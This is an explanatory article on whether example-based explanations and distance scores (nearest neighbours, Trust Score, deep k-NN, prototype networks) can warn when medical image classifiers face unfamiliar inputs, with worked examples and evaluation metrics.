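# Can example-based explanations reveal when a model is outside its competence?

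## What it means for a model to be outside its competence

A model's competence is the range of inputs on which its predictions are reliable enough for their intended use. An ordinary model produces the same kind of output outside that range as inside it. Example-based explanations explain a machine-learning model's output by pointing to data, usually items from its training set. For example, a program that reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray might also display the three training X-rays that it treats as most similar. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) sums up earlier user studies and reports that similar examples generally convince people more than other kinds of explanation do. But convincing people is different from warning them, and a warning matters most when the model should not have answered.

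Suppose a hospital trains a classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories) on its own chest X-rays to report which of a dozen findings are present. The classifier then receives three scans.

One comes from a clinic with a different make of scanner. The patient has pneumonia, which is on the list, so only the look of the image has changed. Researchers call this covariate shift: the inputs look different, but the correct labels are still among those the model can give. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) examines this change between chest X-ray scanners. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also counts poor image quality, a different viewing direction and a different group of patients, such as children for a model that learned from adults. In practice, several things tend to change together. *Where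 are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes how a chest model that moves from Stanford's CheXpert collection to MIMIC-CXR meets new scanners, a new population and a new proportion of sick patients.

Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class the model was not trained to recognize, such as a scan showing a disease that the training labels never covered. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained networks on labels for three chest diseases and held back six others. The networks tended to report "no disease" when a held-back disease appeared alone, which is about the worst answer they could give because the patient may be sent home. They could still detect the diseases they were trained on when a held-back disease was also present.

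The last scan comes from the hospital's own scanner and shows a finding with thousands of training examples, but the classifier still gets it wrong. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point out in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that most inputs to a deployed system will usually be familiar in this way, and that every model makes some errors on them.

Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, while those from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs vary in how much they differ from the training data. Wollek and colleagues (2022) describe how a knee X-ray could reach a lung disease model if staff X-ray several parts of one patient's body and someone mixes up the labels. For that model, the knee X-ray is far-OOD, meaning it barely resembles the training data. A chest X-ray showing a finding the model wasn't trained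 on is near-OOD, and *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses such scans as a deliberately harder test than unrelated photographs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In real hospital data, "unlike the training data" and "probably wrong" are different properties. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on held-out NIH scans, on scans from Stanford and on scans from two hospitals in Hanoi. The counts below follow from their results for one network, DenseNet-121. Each is a number of flags, meaning findings the network reported as present on a scan.

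| | Flag right | Flag wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: scans from the training hospital | 3,388 | 5,908 |
| Unfamiliar: scans from Stanford and Hanoi | 758 | 882 |

All four cells contain cases. The network's flags were wrong more often on the NIH scans (64%) than on the outside scans (54%), the reverse of what one might guess. That does not mean the network reads outside scans better, because the two groups differ in their mix of diseases and in how they were labelled. Software extracted the NIH labels from written radiology reports, so some of the "wrong" NIH flags are probably real findings that the labels missed, whereas panels of radiologists labelled the outside scans. A fairer comparison is how well the network ranks scans with a finding above scans without it. By that measure it did worse at Stanford and better in Hanoi than on the NIH scans, so unfamiliarity alone would not have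 predicted the direction of the change.

A perfect unfamiliarity alarm would go off for every scan from Stanford or Hanoi and for none from NIH. On these flags, it would catch 882 of the 6,790 wrong ones, about 13%, and block 758 right ones. (The 13% is only an illustration, because it depends on how many outside scans are included.) In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated the same kind of alarm on standard sets of small photographs. The most favorable case for the alarm is semantic shift in a classifier that must choose a single class, because every answer about an untaught class is then wrong and the alarm blocks no right answers. Even then, in most of their tests, the perfect alarm missed more than 7% of the errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse under covariate shift.

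Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a warning system by the errors it catches instead of aiming to detect unfamiliar inputs. They add that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. As they brightened a set of photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and the images did not clearly become out-of-distribution at any one step.

Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019) give some support to the other side. In *Chester*, an early browser tool for chest X-rays, they compare a network's training distribution to a radiologist's speciality. A radiologist should decline to diagnose an image from outside that speciality, and their tool declines unfamiliar images because nobody has measured its accuracy on them. On this view, even a correct answer to an unfamiliar scan has no evidence behind it. Guérin's standard seems clearly better for scoring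 a finished test, where the true labels exist. But in a working clinic nobody has the labels yet, and unfamiliarity is one of the few things a program can measure.

A model is competent for a particular use over a range of inputs, and it can still make some errors within that range. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked scans with edema (fluid in the lungs) above scans without it reasonably well. But the team had tuned the cut-off for reporting edema on NIH scans, and with that cut-off the network flagged only one of the 121 Stanford scans that had it. The network was arguably still within its competence there for sorting a worklist, but far outside it for deciding whether a scan showed edema.

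### Embeddings and three kinds of example

Comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether two X-rays are similar. A slight tilt of the patient changes almost every pixel, and, as Poché and colleagues note, similarity between raw inputs reveals something about the data but little about the model. Most methods therefore compare embeddings. In Chapagai and colleagues' setup, DenseNet-121 reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels, layer by layer, to a list of 1,024 numbers, called the embedding. One simple final step turns those numbers into a score for each of 14 findings. The embedding is like a position on a map with 1,024 directions instead of two, and after training, scans that call for the same answer tend to lie close together.

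Scans are close together on this map when they are similar for the network's task, and a doctor may judge similarity differently. Two scans can be neighbours because they show the same disease or because the same machine took both, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the pictures alone. The embedding can also lose information, because training does not reward the network for keeping details it doesn't need to predict its labels. Some information does survive. Shi and colleagues found slightly more usable information about the held-back diseases in the embedding than in the network's final outputs. However, they needed labelled examples of those diseases to find it, and a hospital facing a truly new disease would have none.

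A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training cases whose embeddings are closest to the new input's embedding. For the pneumonia scan, these would ideally be other pneumonia scans, shown with their diagnoses.

Prototypes are stored typical cases, or parts of cases, such as a patch of cloudy lung. Some methods pick them only to summarise a dataset. In others, the model makes its prediction by comparing each new input with its prototypes, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

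Training-data attribution estimates how much each training item contributed to a given output. One method, the influence function, estimates how the output would change if a training item had carried more or less weight during training. The most influential items need not closely resemble the input.

### Examples shown and scores computed

These methods return examples for any input. A search for the three nearest neighbours returns the three closest training cases, however distant they are. One prototype is always the best match, and some training item always has the largest estimated influence.

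The models behind the explanations can also return an answer for images they were not built to read. *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (Yi, Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested a public application that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the left hand. The researchers gave it 50 images from each of eight categories, including elbows, chests, street numbers, faces and houses. It returned a bone age for every image, without a warning and in the same 1.1 seconds on average. For chest X-rays of children aged one to five, its mean estimate was 11.2 years. The paper also cites a report that networks for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays "diagnosed" a photograph of a cat with high confidence.

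Suppose that Covid network had come with a nearest-neighbour explanation. The program would have measured the distance from the cat to every training X-ray and shown the user the closest three. These would have been real chest X-rays, quite possibly of Covid patients, and the same kind of pictures that a real patient's scan would bring up. Poché and colleagues mention the general problem that, where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may be far from the input, which puts their relevance in doubt.

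The examples alone are therefore no warning, but their distance from the input could be. The program computes this distance to find the examples, then usually discards it. Suppose the nearest neighbour of a typical familiar scan is about 5 units away, 95% of familiar scans have a neighbour within 9, and the cat's nearest neighbour is 40 away. A rule that raises an alarm above 9 catches the cat, but it also rejects one familiar scan in twenty, a rate set in advance by the choice of threshold. Hong and colleagues define a detector in this form, as a score and a threshold, with an alarm for every input whose score exceeds the threshold.

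Chester takes the same approach with a different score. A separate network compresses each image and rebuilds it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the chest X-rays the network was trained on. Cohen and colleagues tried the tool on children's X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, many of which scored as outliers. When they made the cut-off stricter, fewer scans remained, but the classifier did better on them. So in this case at least, the score carried some information about the classifier's errors.

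Instead of relying on a threshold, a person could look at the examples and see that they do not fit. This is easy with the cat but much harder with the three hospital scans. A change of scanner may cause an obvious difference in contrast without making the prediction worse. To catch the disease the model was not taught, a reader would have to notice something in the scan that is missing from all the examples, and a reader who can do that may not need the examples. The ordinary error could come with three plausible examples that share the wrong diagnosis.

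### Uncertainty estimates

Any score drawn from examples has to be compared with uncertainty estimates, which are numbers produced by a model, or a group of models, to indicate how uncertain its prediction is. These estimates need no examples.

The simplest measure of whether a model is outside its competence is softmax confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class. A classifier that must choose one class computes a raw score for each. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, effusion and "normal" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts pneumonia with a confidence of 0.67. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established softmax confidence as the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified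 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that it tends to be lower for both wrong predictions and out-of-distribution inputs, and they treated detecting the two as related but separate problems.

The arithmetic also shows a weakness. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same 0.67, because softmax keeps only the differences between scores. An image with little evidence for any class can come out looking as certain as one with plenty. Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, saw the practical result when a network that had learned from 351 chest X-rays confidently labelled a shoulder X-ray as Covid-19. (Models that report several findings at once usually give each its own yes-or-no probability. For these, Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence by how far a finding's score lay from its cut-off.)

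A deep ensemble runs the same input through several networks, trained separately from different random starting points, and averages their outputs. Suppose five networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20 for one scan. The average is 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If all five give 0.60 for another scan, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. Agreement on a middling probability suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, while wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

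Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on after training and runs the same scan several times, with different units off each time. Four runs might give 0.90, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40, for an average of 0.70. A single ordinary run might give 0.88, with no sign that the prediction is unstable.

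Hong and colleagues argue that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities. A model can be uncertain about a familiar scan because two diseases look alike on it, and five networks can agree on an input unlike anything in their training data.

### Measuring a warning

A warning score is only as good as its ranking. Take five predictions in order of confidence, three of them right and two wrong.

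| Confidence | Prediction | Error rate if the program keeps this prediction and all those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0% |
| 0.8 | right | 0% |
| 0.7 | wrong | 33% |
| 0.6 | right | 25% |
| 0.5 | wrong | 40% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the right predictions are the positives. The right prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

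AUROC measures different things depending on what counts as positive. Radiology papers mostly use it for how well a classifier ranks scans with a disease above scans without. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses it for how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In failure detection, it measures how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones, whatever caused the error. A high AUROC on one of these tasks is weak evidence of a high AUROC on the others. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the network ranked disease in Hanoi with an AUROC of 89%, but its confidence separated right flags from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 69%.

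AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores, not on their size. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that make identical predictions. The first is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The second rescales the same probabilities to between 0.9 and 1, so that 0.3 becomes 0.93. This makes it badly calibrated, yet both models have a failure-detection AUROC of 82%. A hospital could use either one, with a different threshold for each.

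FPR@95 measures performance at one threshold instead of across the whole ranking. If the threshold that passes 95 of 100 familiar scans also passes 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones, FPR@95 is 40%. Lower is better. Both measures depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test inputs are. The detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reached an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero on scans of the wrong organ, but an average AUROC of only 68% on scans with a new diagnosis.

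The last column of the table traces a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the predictions a program keeps (the risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage). This measure is the closest to a hospital's decision about how many cases to pass to a human. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half, 42% were wrong.

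Averaging the table's last column gives the area under the curve, about 0.20. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its confidence is no better at picking out errors. A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have with the same number of errors. With two errors in five, that area is 0.13, which leaves an excess of about 0.07. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses this excess area as its main measure for comparing networks of unequal accuracy.

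## Nearest neighbours: distance and agreement

The distances to the nearest neighbours are one possible warning. The neighbours' labels are another, since each training scan has a known diagnosis.

After training, the program runs every training input through the network and stores its embedding with its label. When a new input arrives, the network turns it into an embedding, and the program finds the *k* stored embeddings closest to it, where the developer chooses *k*. The program can then measure how far away these neighbours are and check whether their labels agree with the network's prediction.

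Suppose the network predicts pneumonia and *k* is 10. If the ten neighbours are at the usual distance and nine of them show pneumonia, they give no reason to doubt the prediction. If five of the ten show an effusion instead, the scan lies near the boundary between the two findings and the prediction could easily be wrong. If all ten show pneumonia but lie at four times the usual distance, they are harder to interpret, because the network represents them quite differently from this scan.

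Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask when a stored example applies to an input. One option is whenever it is the closest in the set. Under this rule, if the set contains only chest X-rays, one of them applies even to a photograph of a cat. A reader also can't check that an example is the closest without seeing the whole set. The other option is that an example applies only within a fixed distance. A program using this rule would sometimes have no example to show, which would be a warning that the input is far from every stored example.

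### Distance to the k-th neighbour

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. They rescaled every embedding to length 1, then scored each new input by the distance from its embedding to the *k*-th nearest training embedding. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

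*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every item in the reference data and sets the threshold at the chosen percentile. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) sets the threshold on a separate validation set instead. That seems safer if the reference data are the training data, because the network has been fitted to those items and may place them closer together than new scans from the same hospital. A threshold based on the training items could then reject more than the intended 5% of those new scans.

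The distance to the fiftieth neighbour roughly measures density. If it is small, fifty training items lie near the input, so the network has seen many cases like it. This score assumes no particular shape for the training data, unlike the older Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each class by its average and its spread in each direction, as if every class formed one smooth oval cloud. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on their embeddings and found that it did not hold.

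The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), then mixed in images from other collections at test time, such as house numbers, textures and landscapes. The table gives FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, averaged over the test collections.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
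| Softmax confidence | 58% | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 87% |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 29% | 55% |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance, contrastive training | 11% | 38% |

Contrastive training teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. Without it, the ImageNet result is not very impressive. More than half of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar, and the "energy" score, which is computed from the network's raw class scores and uses no neighbours, had a slightly higher AUROC (86% against 84%).

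Miss rates also vary widely around the averages. On ImageNet without contrastive training, the method missed only 11% of the texture images but 78% of the images from one collection of scenes, more than softmax confidence missed on the same images. For the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, the miss rate rose from the average of 11% to 39% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different classes. Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible detector, but the proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of training data, whereas a new lung disease would presumably appear right beside those regions.

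Chemists have used a similar idea for much longer. A model that predicts a compound's toxicity from its structure often comes with an "applicability domain", the range of compounds for which its developers consider the predictions reliable. Developers often define this range by distance to the training compounds, calculated from chemical properties or structural fragments instead of a learned embedding. The two approaches now overlap. For example, *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of 17 detectors for models that predict the properties of materials, includes the average distance to the 20 or 50 nearest training embeddings.

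### Distance to the competing classes

A familiar scan can still lie between two diagnoses, and distance alone does not reveal this. The Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced to detect wrong predictions, compares two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one ÷ distance to the predicted class

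A score of 4 means the nearest other class is four times as far away as the predicted class. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

The program removes unusual training items before it computes any scores. For each item, it measures the distance to the tenth-nearest item of the same class, then discards a fraction of each class, starting with the items whose distances are largest. Suppose a normal scan mislabelled as pneumonia sits among the normal scans, far from the real pneumonia cases. The classifier wrongly reports pneumonia on a new normal scan, which lies 0.5 from the mislabelled scan and 1 from the nearest correctly labelled normal scan. The Trust Score is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which looks reassuring. If the filter removes the mislabelled scan, the nearest pneumonia case might be 4 away, and the score would drop to 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. However, the filter could also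 discard examples of a rare but genuine form of the disease.

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small public datasets with three kinds of classifier. It picked out both right and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did, although its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Images were a different story. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, it gave little or no improvement over confidence, and they call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". (For these larger datasets they skipped the filter and compressed the embeddings to 20 numbers.)

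They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the task. Both can still be wrong, for example when two diseases look the same on an X-ray.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, replaced the fixed ratio with a small network that learns how to weigh the similarities to the nearest neighbours in every class and the classifier's own probabilities. It beat the Trust Score on both tabular and image data. On one dataset, the classifier's probabilities alone did better than the neighbours alone, so Xiong and colleagues concluded that a good score needs both.

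### Three inputs, two alarms

The two readings can give opposite results. In a hypothetical example with three inputs, an input is flagged if its Trust Score is below 1.5 or if its distance to the nearest training item is more than 9. For 95% of familiar inputs, that distance is 9 or less.

| Input | Distance to predicted class | Distance to nearest other class | Trust Score | Trust Score alarm | Distance alarm |
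|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | no | no |
| B | 20 | 80 | 4 | no | yes |
| C | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | yes | no |

A and B have the same Trust Score, although B is twenty times farther from the nearest training example. The score is a ratio of two distances, so it doesn't reflect their scale. C is close to many training examples, so an alarm based on distance alone would not flag it, but it is almost equally close to two classes. A hospital could catch both B and C by running both alarms, but if each rejects 5% of familiar scans, this could produce up to twice as many false alarms as running one. Neither alarm would flag an unfamiliar scan whose embedding lands where A does.

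An input can be 20 from one class and 80 from the next, as B is, only if some training items lie at least 60 apart. If 60 is also the greatest distance between any two training items, then an input 600 away from the nearest one has a Trust Score of at most 660 ÷ 600 = 1.1, which is low enough to trigger the alarm. So the ratio is more likely to miss inputs that are moderately far out, on the far side of one class, than inputs that are far from everything.

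Subtracting instead of dividing doesn't solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the others, using the network's raw class scores in place of the embedding. With only two classes, the results for A, B and C would be −3, −60 and −0.05. If a low number counts as familiar, as it does for a plain distance, B looks like the most familiar of the three. Xiong and colleagues' similarities do keep the scale, because they shrink towards zero with distance. A's are 0.37 and 0.02, and both of B's are practically zero. But their small network is trained on familiar validation data, which may not include a case like B's, so its output for B is hard to predict.

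### Agreement at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses only the neighbours' labels, but checks them throughout the network by looking for neighbours in the representation each layer produces. If the early layers place a scan among normal scans and only the last layer places it among pneumonia cases, the network may have made a mistake. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst, 2019) describes the method as a search for anomalies in the internal representation.

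Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours at each layer, so a network with four layers yields 300 labels. For each possible diagnosis, the program counts the neighbours whose labels differ from it. Say 60 of the 300 have a label other than pneumonia. To judge whether 60 is a lot, the program compares it with counts for a separate calibration set of 750 familiar scans with known diagnoses. If 300 of those scans have 60 or more neighbours whose labels differ from the scan's true diagnosis, pneumonia gets a value of 300 ÷ 750 = 0.40. The program repeats this for every diagnosis and predicts the one with the highest value, which is called the prediction's *credibility*.

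The method also gives a *confidence*, which is 1 minus the second-highest value. If effusion, the runner-up, gets 0.02, the confidence is 0.98. On unfamiliar inputs, confidence can be high even when credibility is low. For a shoulder X-ray whose neighbours carry a mixture of labels, the best diagnosis might get 0.04 and the next 0.016. Confidence is again 0.98 because no other diagnosis fits, but credibility is only 0.04 because the best diagnosis does not fit either.

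The method hardly changed accuracy on handwritten digits, house numbers or traffic signs, and its credibility scores were much lower than softmax confidence on unfamiliar images. When a network for handwritten digits was shown letters, its average softmax confidence was 33% and its credibility was 6%. For a network for house numbers shown photographs of objects and animals, softmax confidence was 52% and credibility was 15%. When digits were rotated by 45 degrees, a covariate shift, softmax confidence was 31% and credibility was 9% for handwritten digits, compared with 33% and 18% for house numbers.

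Those averages are less informative than they look, because familiar images can have low credibility too. On house numbers, their credibility spread over the whole range. Given how the method computes credibility, a cut-off at 5% should reject no more than about 5% of familiar images. Since the unfamiliar images averaged 15% and 18%, some of them must have passed that cut-off, but the averages don't show how many. The count also ignores distance. Every input has 75 nearest neighbours at every layer, and if they all have the same label, credibility is high however far away they are.

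Papernot and McDaniel also used the neighbours as explanations. An image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours now showed tennis players dressed in white on green lawns. The examples suggested which features had misled the network. But they were all drawn from the class the network had predicted, so their labels could not differ from its prediction.

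### Like and unlike neighbours

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, also show the reader examples from the competing classes. Their explanation consists of the nearest like neighbours, which are the closest training items of the predicted class, and the nearest unlike neighbours, which are the closest items of each of the other classes. An unlike neighbour serves as a simple counterfactual explanation, an example of how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer.

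The detector's score comes from the same search. For each class the model did not predict, the program measures the distance from the input's embedding to a counterfactual for that class. It averages these distances and divides the result by the embedding's distance from the average of all training embeddings. The detector treats an input with a low score as unfamiliar, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. The simplest version uses the nearest unlike neighbour as the counterfactual. Another version starts from the input and copies features from that neighbour until the prediction changes.

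The explanations were tested on a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5, with 6 to 9 treated as unfamiliar. The score reached an AUROC of 89.20% and an FPR@95 of 44.26%, so almost half of the unfamiliar digits still passed as familiar. In one case, the network classified an 8 as a 3. The like neighbours were 3s that did not match it well, and the unlike neighbours showed that the 8 was closer to the 2s. The network also classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, and its nearest unlike neighbours were 5s.

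Stoica and colleagues argue that a reader can tell these two situations apart, because the 8 resembles none of the examples and so must be something new, while the 5 clearly belongs with the 5s. That works for digits because everybody can read them. The distances are much the same in both cases, with another class closer than the predicted one, so the reader has to recognise an 8 to see the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they have only case studies so far and plan to run user studies.

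The method's advantage over *k*-nearest-neighbour distance as a detector varied a lot. On CIFAR-100, the best version cut the average FPR@95 from 53% to 14%. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse (26% against 24%). On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it cut the average from 39% to 34%, but both methods failed to flag about 74% of the test images most similar to the training classes. Stoica and colleagues suspect that the method did so well on CIFAR-100 because the dataset's hundred classes give the score more boundaries to measure.

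### What the scores depend on

Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 has the largest reported effect of any choice. When Sun and colleagues left it out on ImageNet, FPR@95 rose by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to produce longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose two training embeddings are (12, 2) and (5, 1). A familiar input at (20, 3) is 8.1 from the nearer one, while an unfamiliar input at (4, 4) is only 3.2 from its nearest, so the detector rates the unfamiliar input as more familiar. After rescaling, the distances are 0.02 for the familiar input and 0.58 for the unfamiliar one.

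A vector's length can carry information that rescaling discards, but it is not reliable everywhere. *MOOD* used length as a detector for materials and measured an average AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing.

The best *k* depends on how many items the program stores. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, but when they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet images, the best value fell to 10 and the detector worked about as well. *MahaVar* (2026), which also stores 1%, uses 3 for ImageNet. A large *k* is less sensitive to one odd training item, but it can make even typical cases of a rare condition look unfamiliar. If only 30 training scans show a certain finding and *k* is 50, the fiftieth neighbour always lies outside that group.

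A large *k* also bases the score on an image that nobody would think of showing in the explanation. The reader sees the closest three or ten images, while a score with *k* = 1000 uses the distance to the thousandth. ImageNet has about a thousand images per class, so that neighbour is roughly as far away as the edge of a whole class.

Researchers disagree about which layer to use. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between the late layers they tried on images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that detection with CLIP, a model that connects images with text, worked best when it combined three to six intermediate layers. Using fewer layers gave small gains, and using more added noise.

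Many image networks lose information just before the usual embedding, when they average each feature's grid of values into a single number. A 4-by-4 grid filled with 1s has the same average as one with a single 16 and fifteen zeros. On an X-ray, the first could be a faint haze and the second a small bright spot. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this information by multiplying a detector's score by a factor computed from each grid's maximum or spread. This improved detection with *k*-nearest-neighbour distance and other scores, but the gains were marginal on a near-OOD test, telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

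Unusual training items cause problems for distances as well as for the Trust Score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that training embeddings with extreme values were, on average, closer to near-OOD images than to familiar ones, the opposite of what a distance score requires. Jiang and colleagues delete such items, whereas Liu and colleagues keep them and trim their values. They limit each number in the embedding according to how far the training data usually stray from its average, and move any value beyond the limit back to it. If the average is 0.4 and the limit is 0.3 either side, a value of 1.9 becomes 0.7. On their near-OOD test, this lowered the FPR@95 of *k*-nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65 percentage points, without worsening results on far-OOD images. Wrong training labels can also distort the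 embedding, and *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* corrects for them during training, before measuring any distances.

How a network is trained may matter as much as the score. Sun and colleagues attribute much of their success to the compact classes that contrastive training produces. However, Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that classes can become too compact. When Ray added CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each training embedding towards the centre of its class, the classifier became more accurate, but its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 94.8% to 93.7%.

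The two findings are compatible. Contrastive training also pushes different classes apart, while CenterLoss only pulls each class inwards, which Ray argues squeezes the space between classes. The drop is small, though, and Ray measured it on a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, with a final stage that had learned from 5,000 real unfamiliar images. It may not carry over to *k*-nearest-neighbour distance, which reached 89.7% in the same study without any such images. Still, it shows that retraining a classifier can raise its accuracy but weaken the alarm, so a hospital would have to test the alarm again after every retraining.

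## Prototypes: similarity to stored typical cases

A prototype network computes its prediction from the similarities between the input and its prototypes, whereas most nearest-neighbour searches run after a classifier's prediction and don't affect it. An input that resembles none of the prototypes should therefore leave the network with little evidence for any answer. Whether the user can see this depends on how the network turns similarities into a confidence score.

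### From patches to class scores

Most later designs build on ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Its prototypes are small patches of training images. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble stored patches from other clay-colored sparrows.

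The network first reduces an image to a grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers in each cell. Each list is the embedding of one patch of the image, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every patch and every prototype, the network computes the squared distance *d*² between the two lists and converts it to a similarity. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) give the formula in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*:

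similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and 0.69 for a squared distance of 1. It falls slowly towards zero as the distance increases further.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. It multiplies that number by a weight for each class and adds up the results to get the class scores, which softmax converts to probabilities.

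*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes two penalties used during training. One pulls at least one patch of every image towards some prototype of the right class, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The program then finds the training image patch closest to each prototype, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) notes that this patch becomes the prototype. The user therefore sees a piece of a real training image.

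### A visible warning and a missing one

Suppose a network has two classes, pneumonia and normal, with one prototype each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The table shows the distance from each prototype to its best-matching patch.

| Input | *d*² to pneumonia prototype | *d*² to normal prototype | Class scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pneumonia scan | 0.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 and 0.1 | 91% |
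| Unfamiliar image, no patch matches | 9.5 | 10.6 | 0.10 and 0.09 | 50% |
| Unfamiliar image, one patch matches by accident | 0.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 and 0.1 | 91% |
| Familiar scan that matches both prototypes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 50% |

When no patch matches, both class scores are close to zero and therefore to each other, so the model's confidence falls to about 50%, which is a visible warning. An ordinary classifier doesn't tend to do this, because nothing forces its raw scores to shrink as an input gets stranger.

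A confidence of 50% can also mean that a scan resembles both classes. A threshold on the highest similarity would separate these cases, since that similarity is 0.10 for the unfamiliar image and 2.4 for the ambiguous scan.

Neither the confidence nor such a threshold detects an accidental match. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 patch scores for each prototype, so an image can be strange almost everywhere and still get exactly the same scores as a typical pneumonia scan.

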